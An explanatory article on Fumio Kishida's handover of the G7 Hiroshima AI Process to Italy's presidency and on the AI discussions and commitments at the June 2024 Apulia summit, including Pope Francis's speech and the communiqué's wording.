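# Fumio Kishida at the 2024 Apulia G7 summit and the handover of the Hiroshima AI Process to Italy

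## What Italy inherited from Japan

Fumio Kishida was prime minister of Japan from October 2021 to October 2024 and chaired the Group of Seven (G7) in 2023. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. In May 2023 Kishida hosted the group's annual summit in Hiroshima, his home constituency, where the leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process to work together on artificial intelligence. Italy took over the chair on 1 January 2024, and its prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, hosted the next summit in Apulia, in southern Italy, on 13–15 June. By then the process had produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, but no working method for checking whether a developer followed it.

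### The rotating chair

The G7 presidency runs from January to December and passes between the seven countries in a fixed order: France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada. The European Union attends but never holds the presidency. The group has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the G7*. The presiding country sets the year's priorities in consultation with the others, decides the number and subjects of ministers' meetings, and hosts the leaders' summit. It also supplies the resources for the group's work and chooses which outside countries to invite, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025).

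A project started by one G7 chair depends on the next chair's support, because the G7 has no permanent staff to continue it, as a United Nations agency would. Expert groups meet all year and officials in the seven capitals know one another, so a subject can survive the change of chair on 1 January. But if the new chair leaves it off the calendar, ministers have no meeting at which to take it further. Nobody can enforce the commitments in court either, because the leaders end each summit with what The Canadian Encyclopedia, in *G7 (Group of Seven)*, calls a "non-binding communiqué". The Council on Foreign Relations notes in *What Does the G7 Do?* that critics say the G7 often lacks follow-through, which is unsurprising given this design.

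### What existed by the end of 2023

The G7 leaders launched the process at their Hiroshima summit on 19–21 May 2023 to discuss generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request. Their digital ministers did most of the later drafting. On 7 September the ministers held a one-hour video conference and welcomed a report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries.

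The main texts came out on 30 October. In the G7's *Joint Statement* on the Hiroshima AI Process (2023), the leaders welcomed International Guiding Principles and an International Code of Conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems, and called on those organisations to commit to the code. They also gave their ministers until the end of the year to complete a wider policy framework and write a work plan for continuing the process.

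The Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct overlap almost entirely. The principles are a list of 11 short instructions. The code repeats the 11 nearly word for word, calls them actions, and adds detail under each. Three examples from the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* give an idea of how far the detail goes:

- Developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release. This includes internal testing and independent external testing, at several points in a system's life. Among the dangers to look for are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models.
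- Developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, covering the system's capabilities and limitations, the safety evaluations they ran and the results of red-teaming (testing in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave).
- Developers should secure their systems against theft and insider threats. That extends to the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that would let a thief run it.

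Some of this is quite specific for a diplomatic text, but the obligations are loose. The code is "voluntary guidance", its verbs are mostly "should" and "are encouraged to", and phrases such as "as appropriate" qualify many of the actions. The governments presented it as guidance for developers to follow while governments worked on more lasting rules. They also agreed that each jurisdiction could carry out the actions in its own way. Without that clause, the European Union, then about to settle a binding AI Act, and Japan, which was preparing guidelines for business, probably would not have agreed on one text.

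A company could endorse the code, change nothing, and face no consequence. The drafters saw this problem, and the governments promised in the code to develop proposals for "monitoring tools and mechanisms" that would help organisations stay accountable, but they did not describe any.

On 1 December 2023, the G7 digital and tech ministers completed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which the leaders had ordered. Their statement of that date lists its four parts: the OECD report, the Guiding Principles, the Code of Conduct, and cooperation on specific projects, such as tests of ways to counter disinformation. The ministers also widened the audience for the principles by asking everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI to apply the original 11 where relevant. They added a 12th, on promoting trustworthy and responsible use, under which people and organisations should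 improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, that of others.

The ministers described all this as "the first successful international framework" of principles and a code for advanced AI, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it a landmark achievement in its *Diplomatic Bluebook 2024*. The claim to be first is true only with its qualifiers, because the OECD had published AI principles in 2019 and the Hiroshima texts expressly build on them. The new element was a code addressed to the developers of the most advanced systems and backed by G7 leaders. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by the legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa, describes it more narrowly as the first policy package on which the G7's democratic leaders had agreed for steering AI towards human-centred design and individual rights.

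For Italy the more important document was the work plan in the same statement, because the ministers wrote it expressly for the year "under Italy's G7 presidency". It set three tasks:

1. Win support for the principles and the code from governments outside the G7.
2. Press developers to commit to the code, and draw up, with the OECD and others, a proposal for monitoring whether they apply it.
3. Continue joint projects with the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI, an intergovernmental body that supports research and pilot projects) and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency.

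The ministers also planned a website listing the organisations that had committed to the code. On 6 December 2023 the leaders endorsed the framework and the work plan by video conference, and in that day's G7 Leaders' Statement they named AI among the issues they would address under the Italian presidency.

### The handover, December 2023 to March 2024

Kishida and Meloni met for about 25 minutes in Dubai on 2 December, alongside the COP28 climate conference, and agreed that Japan should hand the G7 presidency to Italy "at various levels", as the Prime Minister's Office of Japan recorded in *Japan-Italy Summit Meeting (Summary)* (2023). Nine days later, the ministers responsible for digital policy, Junji Suzuki (Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications) and Adolfo Urso (Italy's minister of enterprise), confirmed that the G7 would advance the Hiroshima process in 2024 on the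 basis of the work plan, according to *Outcomes of Bilateral Meeting* (2023) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

Italy took its first public step on 22 January 2024, when the prime minister's department for digital transformation backed an event in Rome on the Code of Conduct. Alessio Butti, the Italian undersecretary for technological innovation, and Yoichi Iida, a senior official from Suzuki's ministry, were to give the opening speeches. The Istituto Affari Internazionali's agenda for the event, *The G7 Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2024), gave more than half of the two hours to statements by AI companies and other interested parties.

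Meloni flew to Tokyo two weeks later, the first stop on a tour of the other G7 leaders. On 5 February she thanked Kishida for the "tremendous work" of the Japanese presidency, including its attention to "the management of artificial intelligence", and promised to keep working on the same issues, according to the official translation, *President Meloni's press statement with Prime Minister Kishida* (2024). A news agency report in Arab News Japan said Meloni listed AI among the major issues for the June summit, alongside the international order in light of the war in Ukraine. Kishida welcomed Italy's commitment to carry on the results of Japan's presidency, and Meloni said she would take up the baton, The Yomiuri Shimbun reported in *Japan, Italy agree on security cooperation; Meloni takes up G7 baton from Kishida* (2024).

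Meloni's press statement does not mention the Hiroshima AI Process by name. *Intensifying cooperation*, an article on the Italian foreign affairs site Decode39, summarises a more specific interview she gave to the Yomiuri before the visit. In it she promised to pursue AI regulation in continuity with the Hiroshima process, and linked this to her own concern about AI's effect on the workforce. In January she had also named AI and Africa as the main topics of Italy's G7 year. Italy was therefore willing to continue Japan's project, but as one part of an AI agenda with its own priorities.

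The same mixture appears in the declaration that the G7 industry, technology and digital ministers (2024) adopted in Verona and Trento on 14–15 March, with Urso and Butti as co-chairs. The ministers committed themselves to "further advancing" the Comprehensive Policy Framework, including the principles and the code, "in accordance with the workplan", and planned to present progress to the leaders in June. This gave Japan the formal adoption it needed from the new chair. Yet the Hiroshima process takes up only two of the declaration's 62 paragraphs, plus a one-page annex. Much of the rest concerns work that Italy brought in: a toolkit for AI in the public sector, a report on how small firms adopt AI, and a proposed AI hub for sustainable development with a focus on Africa.

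The annex, *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, restates the work plan's three tasks with one substantive change. In December the ministers had pledged to develop a proposal for monitoring tools. In March they pledged to "identify, develop, and introduce" the tools, and added a further reason, to learn what effect the code was having. They set no date for the tools and did not decide who would do the monitoring, which would cover only organisations that chose to commit. The OECD's later reporting framework grew out of this pledge.

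Japan's delegate, the parliamentary vice-minister Junji Hasegawa, praised Italy for keeping the process going and urged the G7 to extend it to countries and companies around the world, including the Global South. After the ministers had adopted the declaration, Hasegawa joined Butti and officials from Canada, which would chair the G7 next, at a public event called "Hiroshima AI Process: The Way Ahead". Involving Canada nine months early was sensible because the project would have to change hands again. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes both meetings in *Results of the G7 Industry, Technology and Digital Ministerial Meeting* (2024).

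### What Japan kept

From January 2024, Italy set the G7 agenda, ran the ministers' meetings and chose the summit's guests. Japan still had a platform at the OECD, where it chaired the annual ministerial council that year for the first time in ten years. The council met on 2–3 May, six weeks before Apulia. Japan had worked through the OECD on AI before. At a G7 ministers' meeting in Takamatsu in 2016, it called for international guidelines on AI research and development, after which the OECD took up the subject and produced its 2019 principles. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes this history in *Results of the Meeting of the OECD Council at Ministerial Level* (2024) and reports that the 2024 council adopted a revised version of the principles.

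Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at a side event on 2 May. In *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event* (2024), he described it as "a voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process", with 49 countries and regions taking part. Members would work to implement the principles and the code, and cooperate so that people everywhere could benefit from safe AI. He said generative AI had a bright side and a dark side, gave disinformation as an example of the dark side, and promised Japanese support for technology to verify who had produced a piece of content. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joined online to thank Kishida and say he hoped the Global South would be involved.

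An Associated Press report in Newsday (2024) described the launch as an international framework for the "regulation and use" of generative AI. That description is too strong, because a government that supports the spirit of a voluntary code is bound to very little.

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the list of the group's 49 members in *Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD)* (2024). The G7 countries and the European Union account for eight of them, and another 24 are other EU member states. The remaining 17 include India, Singapore, Mexico, South Korea, Thailand, Laos and the United Arab Emirates. No African country was on the list, although the G7 ministers had asked in March for outreach to developing countries and Meloni had made Africa a main theme of her G7 year. The group did take the Hiroshima texts to governments that had no part in writing them,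 but its membership was largely European at the start.

Kishida returned to the subject on 21 May in a video message to the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted as the successor to Britain's 2023 meeting on AI safety. He repeated the figure of 49 and said that the Seoul summit and the Hiroshima process complemented each other. He also argued, as he had not in his OECD speech, that deeper international discussion of AI safety was also essential for getting AI developers to carry out the Code of Conduct. He made this argument in a single sentence of the Japanese text, *ＡＩソウル・サミット 首脳セッション 岸田総理発言（ビデオメッセージ）* (2024), and did not explain the connection.

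Later in the message he mentioned Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up in February, and its plan to work with foreign partners on "interoperable" methods of safety evaluation, which work together across borders without being identical. This suggests one reason the code might need the safety talks. Under the code, developers should test their systems for dangerous capabilities, but it sets no standard for an adequate test. If governments agreed on how to evaluate a model, developers would know what the code required, and outsiders could judge whether they had done it. If so, Kishida was right that the code needed the talks. The talks would not have been enough, though, because a company could still decline to run a shared test or keep the results to itself.

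By mid-June the Friends Group had grown slightly. *G-7 agrees to launch action plan over AI impact on labour*, a report on the Apulia summit by the radio station Hit 96.7, put its membership at "over 50 countries and regions". Kishida had thus done much of the work plan's outreach to other governments himself, when Japan no longer held the G7 chair. The monitoring tools were still to come, and he could only ask for them as one of several leaders at a summit chaired by Meloni.

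## The summit session with Kishida and Pope Francis

The G7 leaders discussed AI on the afternoon of 14 June, the second day of the Apulia summit, in a session that also covered energy, Africa and the Mediterranean. Meloni had made it the outreach session, to which the host invites leaders from outside the G7, and Pope Francis spoke first. Kishida reported on the Hiroshima AI Process later in the session, after the press had left. The Vatican published the full text of the Pope's speech, while the Japanese government's account of the summit covers Kishida's report in one sentence.

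### Who was in the room

Ten national leaders came as guests. Four were from Africa (Algeria, Kenya, Mauritania and Tunisia), and the others were from Argentina, Brazil, India, Jordan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The heads of the African Development Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the OECD, the United Nations and the World Bank also came, according to the chair's summary (G7, 2024). At least 24 parties had to share the time, counting the seven G7 members, the European Union and Francis, who was the first pope to attend a G7 summit. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) reported that he entered in a wheelchair to applause, went round an oval table greeting the leaders one by one, and sat between Meloni and the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

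Meloni (2024), in *President Meloni's opening address at the working session 'Artificial Intelligence, Energy, Africa-Mediterranean'*, told the guests that the G7 would never accept a narrative of the "West against the rest". She listed AI first among the subjects she considered most pressing, ahead of the Mediterranean, Africa and climate change. She then introduced two keynote speakers: the Pope, who would speak on AI, and Mohamed Ould Ghazouani, president of Mauritania and chair of the African Union, who would explain what African nations expected. She did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process.

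When the Pope had finished, Meloni thanked him for being willing to stay and listen to the other leaders, which she called "very demanding", and asked the press to leave, ANSA reported. Public accounts of the rest of the session come from what governments chose to publish, usually about their own leaders. For example, *UAE President attends G7 session on AI, energy*, from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports only the remarks of Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who called for collective action on the responsible use of new technologies. Ghazouani's speech is harder to trace because the chair's summary does not attribute points to individual speakers. The summary records that the leaders endorsed African countries' call for a greater voice in international bodies.

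The session probably had little effect on the summit's communiqué. The G7 leaders adopted it at the end of that day's meetings, according to the Italian Government's *Second day of the G7 Summit* (2024), but officials negotiate such documents in advance, and reporters could describe parts of this one before its release.

### The Pope's argument

Speakers had a time limit, so the Pope read out only part of his five-page text and the full version went into the official record, according to Catholic News Service's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024). The leaders therefore did not hear all of the text that the Holy See Press Office published as *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024).

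Francis began by calling AI "an exciting and fearsome tool". He said it could open up knowledge to more people, speed up research and take over exhausting work, but could also widen the gap between rich and poor nations and between social classes. The outcome, as with any tool, depends on how people use it, and he gave the example of sharpened flints, which early humans used both to cut hides and to kill each other. But he thought a knife stays under its user's control, while an AI system can adapt to its task and, if its designers allow it, make choices independently of any person.

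This led him to the speech's main distinction, between a choice and a decision. A machine chooses among options by applying fixed criteria or statistical inference. A human being can also decide, which for the Pope means weighing a situation with the practical wisdom that Greek philosophers called *phronesis*. He concluded that people must always make the decision themselves, even in urgent and dramatic cases, and that human dignity depends on proper human control over the choices AI programs make.

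Pope Francis urged governments to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, and ultimately to ban them. He said that a machine should never make the choice to kill a person. This was the most specific request in his speech and the only one that would require governments to give something up.

His second case was software that some judges use to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend when they consider home confinement. The program uses categories such as ethnic origin, education and credit rating, so it may reproduce the prejudices in those categories, and it cannot account for how people change. The example also shows a difficulty with his own rule, because a judge who signs whatever the program recommends has formally made the decision even though the program determined it. The Pope saw the risk of handing over decisions in practice,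 but he did not explain how a court or an army should distinguish real human control from a signature.

The text is weaker when it turns to the technology itself. The Pope was right that algorithms are not neutral and that programmers often cannot explain how a complex system reached its result. But he also argued that generative AI is really "reinforcing", because it searches large stores of data, repeats what it finds and develops no new analyses or concepts. This describes the models poorly. They produce text from numbers learned in training and do not normally look up passages to rearrange, and the claim that they can produce nothing new has turned out to be false. His worry about students accepting fluent and frequently repeated errors does not depend on this argument, though.

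In the last part of his speech, Francis argued that people who don't agree on a single set of global values can still govern AI together by finding shared principles for resolving particular dilemmas. His example was the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a statement of principles signed in Rome in 2020 and open to religions, international organisations and companies. He ended by defending politics, saying that everyone should use AI well but that "the onus is on politics" to create the conditions for it. After mentioning the mistakes and corruption of politicians, he told the politicians in front of him, "not all of them, some", a remark that Catholic News Service quotes but that is not in the written text.

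The Rome Call is the only AI initiative the Pope named. He did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the Guiding Principles or the Code of Conduct, although his argument for shared principles fits them well. The G7 had written those texts for much the same reason, so that governments with different laws could ask the same things of developers. His speech is not evidence that he endorsed the Hiroshima process or found it inadequate.

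### Kishida's report

According to the Government of Japan's *G7 Apulia Summit* (August 2024), Kishida "presented the progress of the Hiroshima AI Process" in this session. He then said that Japan intended to use all technologies and energy sources, including hydrogen, to help the world cut carbon emissions. Finally, he promised that Japan and African countries would work out solutions together at TICAD 9, the Japanese-led development conference due in 2025.

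Kishida had progress to present, since the ministers had finished the Comprehensive Policy Framework in December and he had launched the Friends Group in May. The August article does not specify which of these he talked about, or whether he pressed the other leaders on the monitoring tools that the G7 had promised but not yet delivered. With three subjects to cover and a time limit on speakers, he can hardly have gone into much detail on any of them.

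The August article is a paraphrase, as are the overviews that Japan issued of individual sessions. In the migration overview, from the same day, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) reported Kishida's points in numbered paragraphs of indirect speech. For a side event on infrastructure on 13 June, however, Japan published the text of his remarks, in which he discussed African transport corridors and repeated a pledge to mobilise more than $65 billion over five years. His remarks on infrastructure can therefore be quoted directly, unlike a government summary of his AI report.

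None of these accounts describes Kishida's report as a reply to the Pope, although both men spoke about AI in the same session and the Pope had agreed to stay. None of the Pope's ten scheduled private meetings that day was with Kishida. Three weeks before the session, in a video message to the AI Seoul Summit, Kishida had spoken of "an urgent need to establish international governance" to reduce AI's risks (Kishida, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit Leaders’ Session*). That is close to what the Pope asked of politicians, but Kishida said it to a different audience.

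News coverage on the day adds little. *G-7 leaders confirm cooperation in dealing with China* (2024), a Jiji Press report in Arab News, covers the substance of the AI discussion in one sentence, reporting that participants "exchanged views on AI regulations". It quotes Kishida only on security, from the lunch session, where he spoke first.

### The chair's summary

The chair's summary of the whole outreach session has five paragraphs on AI, in which the leaders thanked the Pope for an "invaluable intervention" that had "enriched and steered the discussion". They warned that AI could disrupt the labour market and called for human-centred, transparent systems that respect workers' rights. They also wanted to close digital divides and train workers in new skills, and they welcomed Italy's proposed AI Hub for Sustainable Development.

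Neither the Hiroshima AI Process nor the ban on autonomous weapons appears. The ban was the only prohibition the Pope had asked for, so if he did steer the discussion, he did not steer it toward that request.

The communiqué that the leaders adopted the same day welcomed support for the Hiroshima AI Process from countries outside the G7, as Gulf Today's *G7 agrees to launch action plan over AI impact on labour* (2024) reported. Japan's omission from the summary's AI paragraphs therefore does not mean that the leaders ignored Kishida or had dropped the process. The summary shows which work Italy chose to put before its guests. It names several other programmes, including the Mattei Plan, Italy's investment plan for Africa, so the drafters had no general objection to naming initiatives.

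The guest list may explain part of this. India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates had joined the Friends Group by its launch in May, but Algeria, Mauritania and Tunisia had not. In a text issued on behalf of everyone present, it may have been easier to welcome a hub meant to help African countries build AI than a code of conduct that three of the four African guests had not signed up to support.

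### Press conferences and side talks

Kishida took reporters' questions before and after the summit, and the published texts of both press conferences contain nothing on AI. On 12 June, before he left Tokyo, a reporter asked what outcomes he wanted from Apulia and how Japan would support Ukraine. Kishida (2024), in *Press Conference by Prime Minister Kishida Regarding His Attendance at the Upcoming G7 summit*, said that he would build on the results of Hiroshima and stress the rule of law and cooperation with the Global South. He could have mentioned the AI process when asked about outcomes, and the month before he had pledged to take the lead in forming global rules for generative AI, as the news site Nordot (2024) reported. Apparently the AI process was not among the things he most wanted the Japanese public to watch for.

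At his press conference on the Apulia summit on 15 June, Kishida took one question about loans to Ukraine backed by frozen Russian assets and possible sanctions on Chinese companies, and another about the G7 members' differences over China (*Press Conference by Prime Minister Kishida Regarding His Attendance at the G7*, 2024). He answered both at length, and AI would have been off topic. In his closing general assessment, he said that the G7 had "faithfully carried forward the outcomes" of the Hiroshima summit. Those outcomes included the AI process, though he did not single it out.

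The two press conferences were only part of what Kishida put out that week. The *#G7* index page of the Prime Minister's Office of Japan also lists an article he wrote for the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* on 13 June and a separate summary of the AI session. The press conferences are therefore evidence of his priorities in front of reporters, but only weak evidence of how much he cared about the Hiroshima AI Process.

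At her closing press conference on 15 June, Meloni said she was very proud that the G7 had shared Italy's efforts on illegal migration, support for Africa and the management of AI, according to Jiji Press' *伊首相、移民やAIで成果強調 G7サミット閉幕会見* (2024). As host, she had more reason than Kishida to go through the whole agenda. Still, the summit ended with Meloni publicly claiming credit for work on AI, while Kishida, whose government had started the G7's main AI project, talked about Ukraine and China.

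Kishida also had several short conversations on 14 June. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *G7 Summit in Apulia and Bilateral Summit Meetings* (2024) lists conversations with Rishi Sunak, Ursula von der Leyen and Joe Biden before lunch, then with Meloni and Javier Milei of Argentina. After the AI session he held longer meetings with Justin Trudeau of Canada and Narendra Modi of India.

Kishida and Sunak, the British prime minister, discussed "continued areas of deeper cooperation including on AI", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with Prime Minister Kishida of Japan* (2024). The press release also refers to the first anniversary of the Hiroshima Accord, a bilateral partnership covering defence, trade and technology that is separate from the Hiroshima AI Process. The release gives no detail about the AI cooperation and does not connect it to the G7 code.

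Kishida spoke with von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for about five minutes. He congratulated her on the European Parliament elections, and she said she appreciated his decision to take up economic security, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Informal Talks between Prime Minister Kishida and President von der Leyen* (2024).

His talk with Meloni also lasted about five minutes. They welcomed a new Japan-Italy Action Plan, agreed to open formal negotiations on sharing military supplies and services, and praised their joint fighter aircraft programme, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Japan-Italy Prime Ministers’ Informal Talks (Summary)*. The summary does not mention AI. It dates the talk to 15 June, but the office's record of the second day puts it on 14 June, as does the list of meetings in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime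 Minister Kishida Attends G7 Summit 2024 and Summit on Peace* (2024). If 14 June is right, the past and present chairs of the G7 met at 13:40, little more than an hour before the AI session. They may have had nothing left to settle on AI, since Meloni had promised in February to continue Japan's work and the ministers had put that promise into their March declaration.

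## What the Apulia communiqué says about AI

The G7 leaders set out most of their agreement on AI in the "Artificial Intelligence, Science, Technology, and Innovation" section of the communiqué they adopted on 14 June. They promised to continue the Hiroshima AI Process and backed a way to follow up on the Code of Conduct by having developers report on their own practice. They also took up several Italian projects, above all an action plan on AI at work. The section includes no funding for AI and only one date related to the code.

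Kirton (2024), in *The Apulia Summit's Strong Performance*, put the section at 1,389 words, or 7% of the communiqué. The count includes passages on semiconductors, undersea cables and space debris. Kirton directs the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, which counts and grades each summit's promises.

Because the communiqué is not binding, the strength of each statement depends mostly on its verb. The leaders use "we will" or "we commit to" when they promise to do something themselves. They use "welcome" to approve of work that somebody else is doing, and "look forward to" or "encourage" to express a hope. The promises also differ in strength, because a government that promises to "work towards" a result can keep its word without reaching it.

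### The Hiroshima passages

The leaders said it was important to advance the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process and welcomed support from outside the G7, citing the Friends Group as an example. This wording places no obligations on G7 governments and sets no target for new members. It was still useful to Japan because the whole G7 had now approved in writing of a group that Kishida had launched at an OECD event. Kishida told the other leaders that day that he hoped to continue cooperation on the process, according to a Jiji Press report in Gulf Today.

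The leaders promised to "step up our efforts" on the interoperability of their AI rules, share best practices and consult one another more. But in the same sentence they recognised that "approaches and policy instruments may vary across G7 members", and the promise did not require any member to change its laws. The members disagreed about regulation. Maremonti (2024), in *The G7 and AI Governance*, contrasts the United States, which preferred voluntary commitments and thought regulation would slow innovation, with the European Union, which took a risk-based approach. The leaders adopted the European term "risk-based" but tied it to innovation and growth.

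The leaders also committed to "deepening coordination between our respective institutes and offices focused on AI". The wording is broad enough to cover both Japan's AI Safety Institute and the European Commission's AI Office. These bodies were to work towards a shared understanding of risk management and to advance international standards. Kishida had argued for something similar in his message to the Seoul summit in May. The commitment is probably the most useful of the Hiroshima promises, because the code sets no standard for testing. However, the leaders did not themselves link it to the code, and they named no joint test or deadline.

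The passage on following up the code uses weaker verbs but gives more detail. The leaders welcomed their digital ministers' work on a reporting framework "for monitoring" the code and said they "look forward to the pilot", which the OECD was helping to develop, ahead of the ministers' next meeting in October. This wording binds nobody, but the ministers had already pledged in March to introduce monitoring tools, so they mainly needed the leaders' approval to carry on. The October meeting also gave them something like a deadline.

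"Monitoring" is a strong word for the reporting framework, which is a questionnaire in which organisations describe how they apply the code. The leaders provided for no inspections, penalties or independent checks of the answers. Maremonti overstates their request by writing that they called for a "robust monitoring mechanism".

The last Hiroshima item is the brand, a label for organisations that take part in the reporting framework. In the preamble, where they listed their main decisions, the leaders said they would "develop a brand to support the implementation" of the code. In the AI section, they promised only that they "will work towards developing" one.

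The preamble and the AI section also differ on what the label would certify. In the preamble the label supports the code, while in the AI section it identifies organisations that are "voluntarily participating in and implementing" the reporting framework. Under the AI section's version, a developer could earn the label by filling in the questionnaire honestly, even if its answers showed that it followed little of the code. A customer might well assume the label meant more than that. The AI section is more specific, so it is the better guide to what the governments had agreed.

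The G7 agreed the AI code of conduct on 30 October 2023, more than seven months before the Apulia summit. ANSA's *G7 reaches agreement on AI code of conduct* (2023) reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, called on developers that day to sign and implement the code "as soon as possible". In Apulia, the leaders added their support for the pilot and the brand.

### What Italy added

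Jiji's report in Gulf Today led with the action plan on AI at work and noted that discussions under Italy's chairmanship had centred on labour. The plan is the firmest AI promise in the communiqué. The leaders wrote "we will launch an action plan" in both the preamble and the AI section, so the wording does not weaken as it did for the brand. They assigned the plan to their labour ministers and wanted it to cover decent work, workers' rights, retraining and the risks to labour markets. They set no date and left the ministers to decide whether employers would have to do anything.

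In the communiqué, the leaders welcomed Italy's "decision to establish" the AI Hub for Sustainable Development. Italy was to set it up with the United Nations Development Programme to support local AI industries and skills through partnerships. The G7 summary of the outreach session, issued the same day, still described the hub as Italy's "proposal". The commitment was Italy's alone, and the other members promised the hub no funds. The hub also faced a lack of internet access in Africa, which partnerships between AI companies and governments cannot solve by themselves. According to Maremonti, 63% of people there have no access.

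The leaders also welcomed a toolkit to help governments use AI in public services while protecting human rights, although the OECD and UNESCO did not publish it until 15 October, according to Maremonti's references. The leaders used a stronger verb, "we commit", for small firms, but this promise seems hard to break because it is only to "enhancing cooperation" so that more of these firms adopt and develop new technologies, including AI.

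The leaders wrote that the use of AI "must not interfere with the decision-making power of judges" or weaken the independence of the courts. They introduced this with the verb "recognize", stating a principle without promising a law or procedure to protect it. In the same paragraph, they welcomed the new Venice Justice Group, which was to coordinate the G7's judicial and enforcement expertise on global problems, including AI.

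The leaders also mentioned AI in shorter passages, including some in the communiqué's sections on health, economic security and democratic processes. Few of these passages would require a G7 government to do anything new.

| Subject | What the leaders wrote | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | They "encourage our competition authorities to monitor" the AI industry | Encouragement to authorities |
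| AI supply chain | They "encourage transparency" and respect for labour standards at each stage | Encouragement |
| Developing countries | They "seek to promote" tools that share the benefits of AI and advanced computing | Stated aim |
| Biotechnology | They "affirm our commitment" to responsible innovation, including where the field meets AI | Promise without a specific task |
| Health | They "will continue supporting research", including the ethical use of AI, for new treatments | Promise to carry on |
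| Foreign disinformation | They "call on tech companies" to do more against it and against the abuse of AI for it | Request to companies |
| Data security | They "reaffirm the importance of measures" against security risks from data combined with AI | Statement of importance |

### The leaders' text and the Pope's speech

*Pope Francis becomes first pontiff to address G7 summit*, an Associated Press report (Winfield and Chan, 2024), said that the final statement "largely reflected his concerns". This is fair on the broadest points. Francis had warned that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and the leaders promised to work towards closing digital divides. He wanted AI to serve human beings, and they promised a "human-centered" digital transformation. But officials had negotiated most of the text before he spoke, so the overlap is poor evidence that he influenced it. The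 leaders thanked him in the preamble for his presence and "his contribution", but did not mention AI there.

The communiqué's sentence on judges looks closest to the Pope's written text, which criticises software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. He left that passage out of the shortened speech he delivered, along with his criticism of generative AI, and went straight from autonomous weapons to human dignity, according to the transcript from the Holy See Press Office (2024). Winfield and Chan also reported that the leaders had acknowledged the effect on the justice system of "algorithms predicting recidivism", but that example is the Pope's, and the leaders wrote only about AI in the justice sector in general.

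The Associated Press judgement does not hold for lethal autonomous weapons. The Pope read out his call for a ban on them and wanted governments to begin with a concrete commitment to more human control. The leaders recognised "the need for a framework for responsible development and use" of military AI. They welcomed the countries that had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy and the REAIM Call to Action, and encouraged others to join. They wanted military AI to comply with international law, especially humanitarian law, and to enhance international security.

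The phrase "responsible use" implies that armies will use the technology. The leaders did not mention autonomous weapons, but their test could allow a weapon that picks its own targets if it reliably distinguished soldiers from civilians. The Pope would forbid such a weapon however accurate it was, because he thought no machine should choose to kill. A government could defend the leaders' position by arguing that a ban restrains only the countries that accept it, though the leaders did not make this argument.

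They also left out human control, which is more surprising. The Pope had presented it as a first step, and a government that rejected a ban could still have promised that a person would approve every attack. The leaders explicitly protected human decisions from AI only in the sentence on judges.

In his peace message at the start of the year, Francis had called for an international treaty on AI. Winfield and Chan noted that he did not explicitly repeat that call in Apulia. The leaders were far from such a treaty, having just agreed that their own policy instruments could differ.

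### How the G7 Research Group judged the commitments

Kirton called the summit's progress on AI "substantial". His group counted at least 469 commitments on all subjects in the communiqué, the third-highest total in 50 years of summits. He put the number on AI at 24, the same as his count for the 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, but his breakdown adds up to 25, with 21 in the AI section, three in the preamble and one in the health section.

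A later figure from the same group is higher. Scott writes in *G7 France* that AI made up over 85% of 33 technology-related commitments in 2024, which means at least 29. Kirton's table also has 33 commitments on the digital economy, so the two probably started from the same list but differed on which commitments counted as AI.

The group also defines commitments broadly. Kirton's list of Apulia commitments due in 2025 includes a promise to "build on the outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit" and later meetings, but the promise specifies no particular result. The list even includes a sentence in which the leaders look forward to a conference on disability. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how much the leaders agreed to do about AI, though a reasonable measure of how much they wrote about it.

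Rapson (2024) was more critical in *The G7's Response to AI Governance*, a reaction she published for the group on the day of the AI session. She objected that the 2023 Hiroshima framework committed no funds to AI safety research or to carrying out security measures, and that it told developers to adopt security controls without specifying any. She recommended that the leaders at Apulia name the organisations and regulators that would carry out their policies, and commit specific sums.

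The leaders largely did the first of these, naming the OECD as partner for the pilot, the digital ministers for the reporting framework, the labour ministers for the action plan and the UN Development Programme for the hub. Naming the OECD matters most because, as Maremonti argues, work with the OECD and UNESCO can supply some of the continuity that the G7 lacks because its presidency changes. Rapson's point about regulators still holds, since the only regulators the leaders mentioned in the AI section were the competition authorities, and they gave nobody power over a developer that declined to report.

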